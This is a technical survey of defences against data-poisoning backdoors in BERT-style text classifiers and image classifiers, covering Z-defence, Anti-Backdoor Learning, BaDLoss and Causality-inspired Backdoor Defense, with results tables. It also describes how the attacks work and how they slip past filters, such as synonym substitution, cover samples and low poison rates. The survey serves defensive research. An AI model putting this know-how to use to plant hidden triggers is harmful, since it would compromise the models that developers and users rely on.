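Z-Token also works against the syntactic trigger, although that attack inserts no particular word. It found about 99% of the syntactically poisoned samples on SST-2, OLID and QNLI, probably because the template requires an opening clause, so the paraphrases often start with words such as "when" and "if". On AG News it missed 25.9% of the poisoned samples, and adding the paths reduced this to 7.2%.

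### Results at a 20% poison rate

He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data in each of the four datasets and trained BERT on the data that remained after filtering. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 95.9% in every case. The clean accuracies in the table are averages over the three attacks.

| Results with Z-Seq (%) | ASR, rare words | ASR, inserted sentence | ASR, syntactic template | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without defence |
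|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 29.7 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| OLID | 32.8 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| AG News | 0.7 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| QNLI | 5.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 90.5 | 90.7 |

When the triggers are rare words or inserted sentences, the ASR is never more than one point above a clean model's, even on OLID, so the defence could hardly do better. In a separate test on SST-2 and QNLI, Z-Token also brought the ASR below 10% when the triggers were words of medium or high frequency, so it doesn't depend on the trigger words being rare.

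The comparison included four other defences. PCA and clustering look for unusual groups in the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data. DAN compares those representations with the ones for trusted clean samples, and ONION deletes improbable words. PCA and ONION left an average ASR of 98% or more on every dataset. Clustering helped on SST-2 and QNLI but not on OLID or AG News. Only DAN came close to Z-Seq overall. Their averages were almost equal on OLID and QNLI, but DAN was much worse on SST-2 and much better on AG News, where it reduced the ASR of the syntactic attack to 5.8%. Unlike Z-defence, however, DAN needs clean data that the defender can trust.

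### How many missed samples are too many

The filter failed on AG News even though it removed nearly 93% of the poisoned samples. Those it missed made up about 2% of the remaining data, which was enough for an ASR of 99.5%. He and colleagues tested Z-Token against the syntactic trigger at four poison rates, and the lower rates show the relationship between missed samples and ASR more clearly. The approximate counts below are the share of poisoned samples that Z-Token missed multiplied by the number of poisoned samples in the dataset.

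| Poison rate | SST-2, samples missed | SST-2, ASR (%) | QNLI, samples missed | QNLI, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 | 38.2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 24 | 20.8 | 35 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 34 | 23.9 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 162 | 37.3 | 100 | 19.6 |

The attack success rate (ASR) depends much more on how many poisoned samples the filter misses than on the poison rate. On SST-2, a 1% attack succeeded about as often as a 20% attack because the filter missed 17.1% of its poisoned samples, compared with 1.2% for the larger attack. With 1% of QNLI poisoned, Z-Token caught nearly all the poisoned samples, while DAN missed 71.8% and clustering missed 99.3%, and the ASR stayed above 83% for both.

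The number of poisoned samples that a model can tolerate also depends on the model, so a filter that is good enough for one may be inadequate for a more accurate one. He and colleagues trained several models on the same filtered version of QNLI, which still contained roughly 100 poisoned samples. The syntactic trigger succeeded on 19.1% of inputs for BERT-base and 60.3% for RoBERTa-base, a related model with higher clean accuracy. On SST-2, the differences between models were small.

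### Innocent words that predict a label

Gardner and colleagues call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, whether or not anyone planted it. They acknowledge that a cue like "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, but object that it doesn't test whether a model understands language. A company training a sentiment classifier usually just wants accurate classification, so it would treat "amazing" as a useful cue and "cf" as an attack.

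Z-defence can't make this distinction, which is difficult for any defence that treats strong features as suspect. It relies on triggers having much more extreme scores than ordinary words. He et al. note that some harmless words also fall beyond the cut-off, so the filter deletes clean examples. If "awful" crossed it, the filter would delete the negative reviews containing the word and keep any positive ones, which would wrongly teach the model to associate "awful" with positive reviews.

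Z-Seq deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and the attack. Many of these deletions came from the syntactic paths, because there are few of them and clean sentences share them with poisoned ones. Trigger words can cause the same problem. On SST-2, where the inserted sentence was "I watched this movie", Z-Token deleted 24.6% of the clean examples, probably because many film reviews contain "this" or "movie". On OLID, where the inserted sentence was "no cross, no crown", it deleted 3.9%.

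These deletions did little harm to clean accuracy. Even when He and colleagues ran Z-Seq on unpoisoned data, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. SST-2, AG News and QNLI each have more than 60,000 training examples, so the filter could discard many and still leave enough to learn the task. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the model became worse on sentences that resemble the deleted ones.

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) had already proposed a defence that deletes the suspicious words and keeps the examples. It removes every word with a z-score above 3, so it would remove the word in the earlier calculation, which appeared in 300 examples, only 60% of them with the target label. The defence lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by about one point.

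### Synonyms, styles and combinations

Both defences need a feature that the defender can list and count, and the wrong choice can make the filter useless. When He and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, the ASR for rare-word triggers returned to 100% on SST-2 and QNLI. The attack inserts trigger words at random positions, so "cf" has a different neighbour each time and no pair becomes frequent enough to stand out.

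Longer lists don't solve the problem when a trigger combines two ordinary words. Suppose 300 poisoned reviews contain both words, and each word also occurs in 3,000 other reviews, split evenly between the labels. With $p_0 = 0.5$, each word has a z-score of about 5.2, no higher than many innocent words. The pair has a z-score of 17.3, but the defender would have to count pairs to find it. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs and more than three trillion possible triples.

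Two later tests used attacks that spread the trigger over many words. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested synonym substitution, in which the attacker trains a model to replace words with synonyms in a way that reliably activates the backdoor. For example, "hits its mark" becomes "touches its mark". *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) added the attack that Gupta and colleagues had designed alongside their defence. This attack repeatedly picks the word whose z-score it can raise the most and adds that word to examples of the target class through natural-looking edits. The resulting triggers are words such as "just", "really" and "film". Both tests used a 20% poison rate.

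| Z-defence in the 2024 tests (%) | Synonyms, poisoned samples missed | Synonyms, ASR | Synonyms, floor | BITE, ASR | BITE, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 22.4 | 51.9 | 41.4 |
| OLID | 45.7 | 94.4 | 49.6 | 63.1 | 30.7 |
| AG News | 35.7 | 98.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 24.3 | 98.5 | 13.4 | 49.8 | 35.2 |

Synonym substitution defeats the filter completely, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the filter's dependence on lexical and syntactic features. BITE is less successful against the filter, which makes sense because it raises the same score that the filter looks for. The two papers share authors with the original defence, so a rival's poor implementation can't explain the filter's bad results.

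There is less evidence for triggers that are writing styles. In 2023, He and colleagues had no results for them because they couldn't obtain the code for the style attack they wanted to test. Gupta and colleagues tried their word-deleting defence on SST-2 with 5% of the training data rewritten in the style of the Bible, in a clean-label attack. The ASR fell only from 31.5% to 27.9%. It fell from 49.9% to 33.9% for the syntactic template and from 66.2% to 56.7% for BITE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such attacks scatter many weakly suspicious words through each sentence. A defender can add new features for each new kind of trigger, but He and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other.

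In 2025, Liu, Tang and colleagues suggested that defences based on spurious correlations may be especially promising as triggers become more diverse and harder to notice. The results for synonyms are evidence against this for defences that count features, but not for methods such as DPoE, which don't need a list of features. *SEEP* doesn't count words either. It trains a model on the poisoned data, selects the 1% of samples that the model fits most confidently over the course of training, and then adds samples with similar internal representations. Deleting all of these reduced the ASR of synonym substitution to 15.6% on QNLI, 20.1% on AG News and 29.4% on SST-2, but only to 76.9% on OLID.

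## Anti-Backdoor Learning: using how fast samples are learned

A filter that counts words requires the defender to decide in advance what a trigger might look like. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence for image classifiers proposed by Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), instead picks out the training samples that the model learns fastest and then trains the model to stop predicting their labels. Just Train Twice does almost the reverse, giving extra weight to samples the model hasn't learned.

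### A loss that falls too fast

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks separately. They compared the average loss on clean and poisoned images after each epoch, or pass through the training data. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs than the loss on clean images. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. These included BadNets, which adds a small fixed patch, Blend, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, and Dynamic, which makes a different trigger for each image. The researchers also recorded the losses for three attacks on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images, and on a 12-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet.

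"Anti-Backdoor Learning" describes the speed at which models learn poisoned samples as a basic weakness of backdoor attacks. It argues that an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger would fail or need many more poisoned samples. In the paper's measurements, the speed also depended on the poison rate. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at 10% than at 1%.

Deleting low-loss images after a few epochs would not work well. The curves are averages, so some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point and the deletion would miss them, and some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

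### Widening the gap

ABL therefore begins with a loss function that stops clean images from catching up. Write $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one example, $D$ for the whole training set and $\gamma$ for a threshold. In the first stage, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent, training minimises

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big].$$

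Training proceeds as usual until a sample's loss falls below the threshold $\gamma$, when the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The usual setting of $\gamma = 0.5$ corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the label, so the model never becomes very confident about most clean images.

The formula treats poisoned images in the same way, and Li and colleagues explain only that the loss on these images drops too fast for the threshold to hold it. This could happen because the push back toward the threshold weakens as the loss falls. The gradient on the label's logit has a size of one minus the label's probability, which is 0.39 for an image that has just crossed the threshold but only 0.01 for one whose label has reached a probability of 0.99. A clean image whose loss slips just below the threshold would therefore return to it, while a poisoned image whose loss drops far below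 it would mostly stay there.

After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. The researchers checked how many of these were poisoned in a BadNets attack with a 10% poison rate, where about 10% of a random selection would be poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the isolated images (%) | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26 | 89 | 21 |
| Local gradient ascent, $\gamma$ of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

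A higher $\gamma$ widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses, but also makes training less stable and can prevent the model from learning the real task. The exact form of the loss matters less. The flooding loss $|\ell - b| + b$, an existing remedy for overfitting, also keeps losses from falling below a chosen level $b$ and worked about as well on four attacks.

The turning epoch determines when isolation happens. Moving it from 20 to 10, 30 or 40 made little difference for BadNets, whose ASR stayed between 1.1% and 4.1%. For Dynamic, the ASR ranged from 18.5% to 25.3%.

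### Unlearning the link

Write $\hat{D}_b$ for the isolated images and $\hat{D}_c$ for all the others. The second stage minimises

$$L_2 = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_c}[\ell] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_b}[\ell].$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest. In the experiments, this stage ran for only the last 20 of 100 epochs, at a very low learning rate. In the 60 epochs between isolation and this stage, the model trained on the full dataset, including the poisoned images, to recover its clean accuracy. ABL lets the model learn the backdoor, then removes it before training ends.

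| ABL at a 10% poison rate (%) | ASR without defence | ASR with ABL | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of ten attacks | 97.7 | 7.7 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| GTSRB, average of five attacks | 99.4 | 7.3 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet subset, average of four attacks | 99.6 | 6.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 |

The best of three other defences reached an average ASR of 20.4% on CIFAR-10, and it needed trusted clean data, which ABL does not. ABL's small gains in clean accuracy probably come from data augmentation (random crops, flips and masked patches), which it used in its middle 60 epochs. The undefended models trained without augmentation because it can weaken a backdoor. On unpoisoned data, ABL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

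Anti-Backdoor Learning worked less well against some attacks than the averages suggest. On CIFAR-10 the ASR remained at 16.2% for Blend, 18.5% for Dynamic and 29.8% for a composite attack built from ordinary image features. A model with no backdoor, 85% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would have an ASR of about 2%, so these backdoors partly survived. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is difficult because its trigger merges with the background and resembles patterns that occur in clean images.

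### Why 500 images can outweigh 4,500

With a 10% poison rate and a 1% isolation rate, ABL isolates at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. At least 4,500 stay in the training set with the attacker's label, so deleting the isolated images doesn't remove the backdoor. When Li and colleagues retrained a model from scratch without them, BadNets still had an ASR of 100%. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images left it at 99.98%. Z-defence had the same problem on AG News. Gradient ascent on the 500 isolated images, by contrast, lowered the ASR of BadNets to 3.0%.

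The second loss function helps to explain the difference. Each of its two terms is an average over its own set, so each isolated image has a weight of 1/500, 99 times the 1/49,500 weight of any other image. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a target label, so weakening the link between the two for the 500 isolated images also weakens it for the 4,500 left in the training set. Training on those 4,500 still strengthens the link, but their total weight is only about 0.09, compared with 1 for the isolated images.

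The same weighting magnifies the harm from isolating clean images by mistake. At the 26% precision of ordinary training, 370 of the 500 isolated images would be clean, and the model would unlearn them with 99 times the usual weight. In one test, raising the isolation rate from 1% towards 20% reduced the ASR further but also reduced clean accuracy, because more clean images ended up in the isolated set. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks in that test.

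Tests with higher poison rates fit this account. At a 50% poison rate, the poisoned images outside the isolated set have a combined weight of 0.49, and ABL still reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.0% for BadNets and to between 16% and 27% for three other attacks. At 70%, the weight is 0.70, and the ASR was 62.3% for Blend and 69.4% for Dynamic. Few defenders would face so much poison. Li and colleagues also report good results at a more realistic poison rate of 1%, where the ASR was between 0% and 13.4% for six attacks.

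### When the model learns poisoned samples late

Later studies agree that models often, but not always, learn poisoned samples first. *BackdoorBench* confirmed the usual pattern in 2024 but found some BadNets cases in which the loss on poisoned samples was no lower than on clean ones.

The most detailed contrary evidence comes from Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and followed the loss on each attack's images over time. Most of the attacks had a poison rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in the main ABL experiments. They describe four of the loss curves from a run in which all seven attacks were present at once:

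| Attack | Poison rate | Loss on poisoned images compared with clean ones | ASR without defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel patch | 1% | Roughly the same | 91.6 |
| Single pixel | 1% | Higher throughout | 35.0 |
| Change to the image's frequencies | 1% | Higher at first, lower later | 100.0 |
| Narcissus, an optimised trigger | 0.05% | Higher at first, lower later | 99.9 |

The last two rows are counterexamples to the claim that a strong attack must be learned quickly. By the end of training the model had learned both triggers almost perfectly, but early on it fitted clean images better. When Narcissus was the only attack, its images had higher loss than clean images until epoch 10, so a defence that selected low-loss images before then would have favoured clean images over poisoned ones.

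The poison rate probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2021 results. Alex and colleagues found that the model learned a blended random-noise trigger more slowly than clean images at low poison rates but faster at high ones. With batches of 128 images, a 10% poison rate puts about 13 triggered images in every batch, while Narcissus's 25 triggered images appear in roughly one batch out of 16. This supports what Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues predicted, that a trigger in only a few samples won't be easy to learn. The 2026 study *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* also reports that at a 1% poison rate, BadNets and Blend become harder to distinguish from clean features that a network learns easily.

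Alex and colleagues based their defence, BaDLoss, on the assumption that poisoned samples are learned unusually fast or unusually slowly. BaDLoss records the loss on every training image after each epoch and compares each image's loss curve with those of 250 images known to be clean. It then deletes the 40% of images whose curves differ most from their nearest clean neighbours and retrains the model. Against single attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 79.2% to 4.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

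In the same test, ABL had an average ASR of 81.3%, no better than having no defence. However, gradient ascent had proved unstable, so Alex and colleagues replaced that step of the method by deleting the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retraining from scratch. The result shows that low loss failed to identify enough of the poisoned images, even though they deleted 7,500 images and at most 500 were poisoned. It doesn't show whether unlearning a small, precise set would have worked. Li and colleagues got an ASR of 3.0% for BadNets at the same 1% rate, but they used a different network, optimiser and patch, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

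The two defences also deleted different amounts of data. With all seven attacks present on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss had an average ASR of 82.2% when it deleted 10% of the images and 60.2% when it deleted 20%. Removing the 15% with the lowest loss was about as good, with an average ASR of 63.9%. On GTSRB, BaDLoss was clearly better, with 48.2% and 35.9%, compared with 86.2% for removing the lowest-loss images. However, it discarded 52.5% of the clean images in GTSRB's rarest classes and 25.5% in the most common ones.

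An attacker can also slow the learning of a trigger. Li and colleagues knew of no way to do this without interfering in the training process, but *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can do it by adding cover samples to the data. A cover sample contains the trigger but keeps its correct label, like a negative review with "cf" that is still labelled negative. Poisoned datasets normally lack such samples. They give the model conflicting evidence about the trigger, so it fits the clean samples first, but they also weaken the backdoor.

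Even when poisoned samples are learned first, the gap in loss between them and clean samples may not last. *LoSplit* defends networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. In this setting, an early drop in loss spreads from the attacker's nodes to clean neighbours. LoSplit therefore searches for the epochs at which the losses differ most, whereas ABL uses a turning epoch set in advance.

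Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that some clean images end up with losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold can separate the two precisely. Their method, HARVEY, improves the separation over several rounds. It takes the half of the data with the lowest loss, which has a higher poison rate than the whole, and trains a new model on it while making that model unlearn the other half. Local gradient ascent with a much lower threshold, $\gamma = 0.01$, limits what the model learns from clean images in the selected half. After several rounds, the model has learned the backdoor far better than the real task and can identify poisoned images for deletion. The paper reports an ASR below 2% on each of six attacks. Five had a 10% poison rate, and the sixth, a clean-label attack, altered at least half of the target class. If a model learned a rarer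 trigger late, the first low-loss half could leave out most of the poisoned images, and the later rounds would start from the wrong selection.

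## Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense: training against a deliberately biased model

Anti-Backdoor Learning lets a model learn the backdoor and then makes the same model unlearn it. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), which uses two models. A biased model trains briefly so that it learns the backdoor, and the main model trains to have as little in common with the biased model as possible. CBD is named for the causal description of poisoning it is derived from, but much of its training procedure comes from earlier debiasing methods.

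### The attack as a confounder

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Quantifying Health's *Front-Door Criterion to Adjust for Unmeasured Confounding* gives the example of depression severity. If it influences both whether patients receive a treatment and their quality of life, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients gives a biased estimate of the treatment's effect.

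Zhang and colleagues describe a poisoned dataset in the same way, with three variables: the image $X$, its label $Y$, and the attack $B$, which equals 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. An arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ because the content of an image determines its correct label. The attacker adds two more arrows, $B \to X$ by inserting the trigger and $B \to Y$ by changing the label. These connect the image and label along a false path, $X \leftarrow B \rightarrow Y$, in addition to the direct one, and ordinary training uses both.

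If an analyst can observe a confounder, the standard correction is to look at each of its values separately and average the results:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{B \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B)\,P(B).$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting the image by intervention instead of observing it. This formula is known as backdoor adjustment, a name from causal inference that is unrelated to backdoor attacks. A backdoor path is any path from cause to outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause.

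A defender can't apply the formula without knowing which images are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger and the real content both leave traces in a network's internal representations, and try to separate the two there.

### Two models and three terms

The biased model trains on the whole poisoned dataset with ordinary cross-entropy for about five epochs, after which its parameters stay fixed. The main model then trains for 100 epochs on the same data. Write $R$ for the biased model's representation of an image, taken from its second-to-last layer, and $Z$ for the main model's. Each is a list of 64 numbers. The main model's objective is to minimise

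$$\beta\, I(Z;X) \;-\; I(Z;Y) \;+\; I(Z;R).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another and is zero when they are independent. The first two terms form an existing method called the information bottleneck, which keeps what helps predict the label and discards other details of the image. The last term penalises information that the main model's representation shares with the biased model's. None of the three terms can be computed directly for a large network, so CBD replaces each with something simpler.

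For $I(Z;X)$, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound by treating each representation as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$I(Z;X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu(x)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d \big(\sigma_d^2 - \log \sigma_d^2 - 1\big)\Big].$$

"Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense" then sets $\sigma$ to zero, so that each image has a single fixed representation, and keeps only the penalty on its squared length, $\|\mu(x)\|^2$. The full bound is infinite at $\sigma = 0$. The remaining penalty is a standard form of regularisation, with a coefficient $\beta$ between 0.00001 and 0.001.

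Maximising $I(Z;Y)$ amounts to minimising cross-entropy. But $Y$ includes the attacker's labels, which the trigger predicts well, so this term alone would reward the main model for learning the backdoor. CBD therefore multiplies each image's cross-entropy by the relative-difficulty weight from Learning from Failure. This weight is small when the biased model's loss is much lower than the main model's.

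For $I(Z;R)$, CBD uses a discriminator, a small network with two layers that receives pairs of representations. In a real pair, $z$ and $r$ come from the same image. To make false pairs, CBD shuffles the representations within a batch so that $z$ comes from one image and $r$ from another. If both models represent the trigger, they agree about its presence in every real pair but often disagree in false ones, and the discriminator can tell the pairs apart. The two networks train against each other on

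$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[D_\phi(z,r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{false pairs}}\big[D_\phi(z,r)\big],$$

where $\phi$ are the parameters of the discriminator $D$ and $\theta$ those of the main model. The discriminator learns to score real pairs higher than false ones, and the main model learns representations that remove the difference. A limit on how sharply the discriminator's output can change keeps training stable. With that limit, the objective approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of pair, which is a different quantity from mutual information. Both are zero when $Z$ and $R$ are independent, so the substitution is reasonable as long as the discriminator is good enough to notice any dependence.

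### What independence adds to the weights

CBD is similar to the debiasing methods, apart from its independence term. Just Train Twice also stops training its biased model early. Zhang and colleagues cite Learning from Failure for its finding that networks prefer easy correlations, but not as the source of the weights.

In Learning from Failure, both models train to the end, and Kuang and colleagues found that clean accuracy suffers when the biased model learns the real task from examples without a shortcut. CBD stops training the biased model early, while its loss on clean images is still fairly high. As the main model's loss on those images falls below the biased model's, the images' weights rise towards 1. This probably explains why CBD avoids the large drops in accuracy that Kuang and colleagues measured.

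The weights also limit how fast the main model can learn the backdoor. Let $b$ be the biased model's loss on a poisoned image and $c$ the main model's. The weight is then $b/(b+c)$. If training treats it as a constant, the push towards the attacker's label has size

$$\frac{b}{b+c}\,\big(1 - e^{-c}\big) \;\le\; \frac{bc}{b+c} \;<\; b.$$

For each image, the push is always smaller than the biased model's loss. In a dataset like CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned images and $b = 0.01$, the total push stays below 50. Under ordinary training, it would start at 4,500 if the main model initially gave each of the ten classes equal probability. But all of the remaining push is towards the target label, and no training image pushes the other way.

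The independence term can penalise the main model for representing the trigger, whereas the weights only reduce the incentive to learn it. If the biased model's representation reveals whether an image contains the trigger, a main model whose representation is fully independent of the biased model's can't give the target label to triggered training images more often than to the others. In a dirty-label attack on images from all ten classes, that would be about 10% of the time, which is also how often the target label would be correct.

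The term can reduce the main model's accuracy, because the biased model also learns something about the real classes. If two classes are equally common and the biased model identifies the right one 80% of the time, its representation carries at least 0.28 bits of information about the class. Any main model that classifies perfectly must share at least that much information with it, so full independence would require the main model to be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the biased model may learn part of the real task and that independence may remove useful information.

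The CBD paper reports no experiment that leaves out the weights, the independence term or the length penalty, so its results can't show whether CBD needs the independence term or would work as well with the weights alone.

### Whether the causal account does any work

The causal graph describes a dirty-label attack well and gives a reason to learn representations without the trigger, but it doesn't show how to find the trigger. For that, CBD assumes that the biased model learns the backdoor before the task. This assumption doesn't follow from the graph; Zhang and colleagues take it from Anti-Backdoor Learning and check it with loss curves.

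The adjustment formula wouldn't solve the problem even if the defender knew which images were poisoned. For an image with a trigger, it requires the distribution of labels among images that look the same but haven't been poisoned ($B = 0$). A poisoned dataset normally contains no such images, so this part of the formula is undefined. The same lack of counterexamples makes backdoors hard for debiasing methods.

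The graph also doesn't fit clean-label attacks such as SIG, one of the six attacks in the main experiments. SIG mixes a wave pattern into images that already belong to the target class. The attacker changes no labels but chooses images by their label, so the arrow runs from $Y$ to $B$ rather than from $B$ to $Y$, and the attack is not a common cause of image and label. *Mendata* (2023), which used CBD for comparison, describes CBD as a defence against dirty-label attacks.

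The abstract of the conference version makes a stronger claim, that CBD employs front-door adjustment. This technique is for confounders that nobody has measured. As Quantifying Health explains, it needs a mediator, something through which the cause affects the outcome, that is unrelated to the confounder. In the treatment example, side effects might serve. With $Z$ as the mediator, the formula would be

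$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(z \mid X) \sum_{x'} P(Y \mid x', z)\,P(x').$$

CBD doesn't calculate or approximate this sum. It is also unclear whether $Z$ qualifies as a mediator, since the dataset's labels existed before the network and don't depend on its representations. Zhang and colleagues make no such claim in the abstract of their preprint, where they describe the same method as "inspired by the causal understanding".

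The causal account therefore motivates the loss but does not justify it. A researcher could arrive at the same algorithm by adding a penalty to Learning from Failure, taken from work on disentangled representations, which Zhang and colleagues also name as an inspiration. Later defences also use causal ideas. *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models* uses front-door adjustment to defend text models, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists MCCI, a training method that uses causal modelling to separate triggers from the true classes.

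### Results in the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, with a poison rate of 10%. The attacks on the first two datasets were BadNets, Blend, Dynamic, SIG, Trojan (which uses a visible patch) and WaNet (which slightly warps the image). They left out Dynamic and WaNet on the ImageNet subset because they couldn't reproduce those attacks there. They compared CBD with defenses including ABL and DBD, the latter of which learns image features without labels before training the classifier.

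| Averages at a 10% poison rate (%) | ASR without defence | ASR with ABL | ASR with DBD | ASR with CBD | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with CBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| GTSRB | 99.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 85.7 | 87.9 |

A CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, with 87% accuracy and evenly spread errors, would have an ASR of about 1.4%, so CBD's average leaves little room for improvement. On unpoisoned data, CBD lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on the ImageNet subset and 1.2 on GTSRB. It added 10% to 20% to the training time, whereas DBD took more than four times as long as ordinary training.

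CBD was weakest against WaNet, with an ASR of 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on GTSRB, and against SIG on GTSRB, with 5.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the biased model has more trouble learning WaNet's image warping than a patch trigger, so the main model has less of a learned backdoor to train against. They explain the SIG result similarly, since its pattern blends into the background, and count this as a limitation of the method.

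They also varied the poison rate on CIFAR-10:

| ASR with CBD (%) | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoned | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% poisoned | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 20% poisoned | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 50% poisoned | 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

The ASR rises with the poison rate, even though a biased model should find it easier to learn a trigger that appears more often. One likely reason is that the small effect each poisoned image still has on training adds up over more images. The good results at a 1% poison rate are harder to reconcile with the 2025 finding by Alex and colleagues that a network doesn't always learn rare triggers first. Zhang and colleagues' published loss curves all use a 10% poison rate, so they don't show what the biased model had learned after a few epochs at 1%.

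Results were similar with a deeper version of the same network and with an image transformer, where the ASR was at most 3.8% for four attacks. Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2023, and some later tests were much less favourable. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, CBD left an average ASR of 34.7% on CIFAR-10 with a different network, ResNet-18. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) ran defences five times with different random seeds and found that CBD's ASR varied widely between runs and its clean accuracy fell.

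### Stopping the biased model too early or too late

CBD's sample weights and independence term both depend on the same frozen biased model, so both fail if that model hasn't learned the trigger. The biased model's loss on poisoned images is then high, so these images get large weights. Its representation also doesn't encode the trigger, so the main model can learn the trigger even if its own representation is independent of the biased model's.

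The next table shows how the weights change with the stopping point. The biased model's losses are invented for illustration. The main model's loss starts at 2.3, the loss for an even guess among ten classes, and later falls to 0.1.

| When the biased model stops | Kind of image | Biased model's loss | Weight at the start | Weight later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Poisoned | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
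| Too early | Clean | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| At a good time | Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| At a good time | Clean | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Too late | Poisoned | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Too late | Clean | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

If training of the biased model stops too early, poisoned images get more weight than clean ones, as they do in Just Train Twice. If it stops too late, the main model still does not learn the backdoor, but clean images lose much of their weight. By then the biased model's representation also contains more information about the real classes, so the independence term pushes the main model to discard information it needs for the task.

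A good stopping point exists only if the biased model learns the trigger well before it learns the task. At a 10% poison rate, its loss on poisoned images was close to zero after five epochs, while its loss on clean images was still falling. This may not hold for rarer triggers. In Alex and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger network, images poisoned with Narcissus had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10. If the biased model learned this way, it would be the wrong model to train against after three, five or eight epochs, the only training lengths Zhang and colleagues tried.

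They don't report separate results for the three lengths. They chose the length and $\beta$ by accuracy on held-out parts of the training set, which also contain poisoned images, so this criterion favours models that keep the backdoor. With 10% of images poisoned by BadNets, an undefended model would score about 87% on the held-out images, and CBD's model about 79%. The low ASRs suggest that the criterion did no harm in these experiments, perhaps because all the settings they tried removed the backdoor. On a harder attack, it could lead a defender to pick the setting that protects least.

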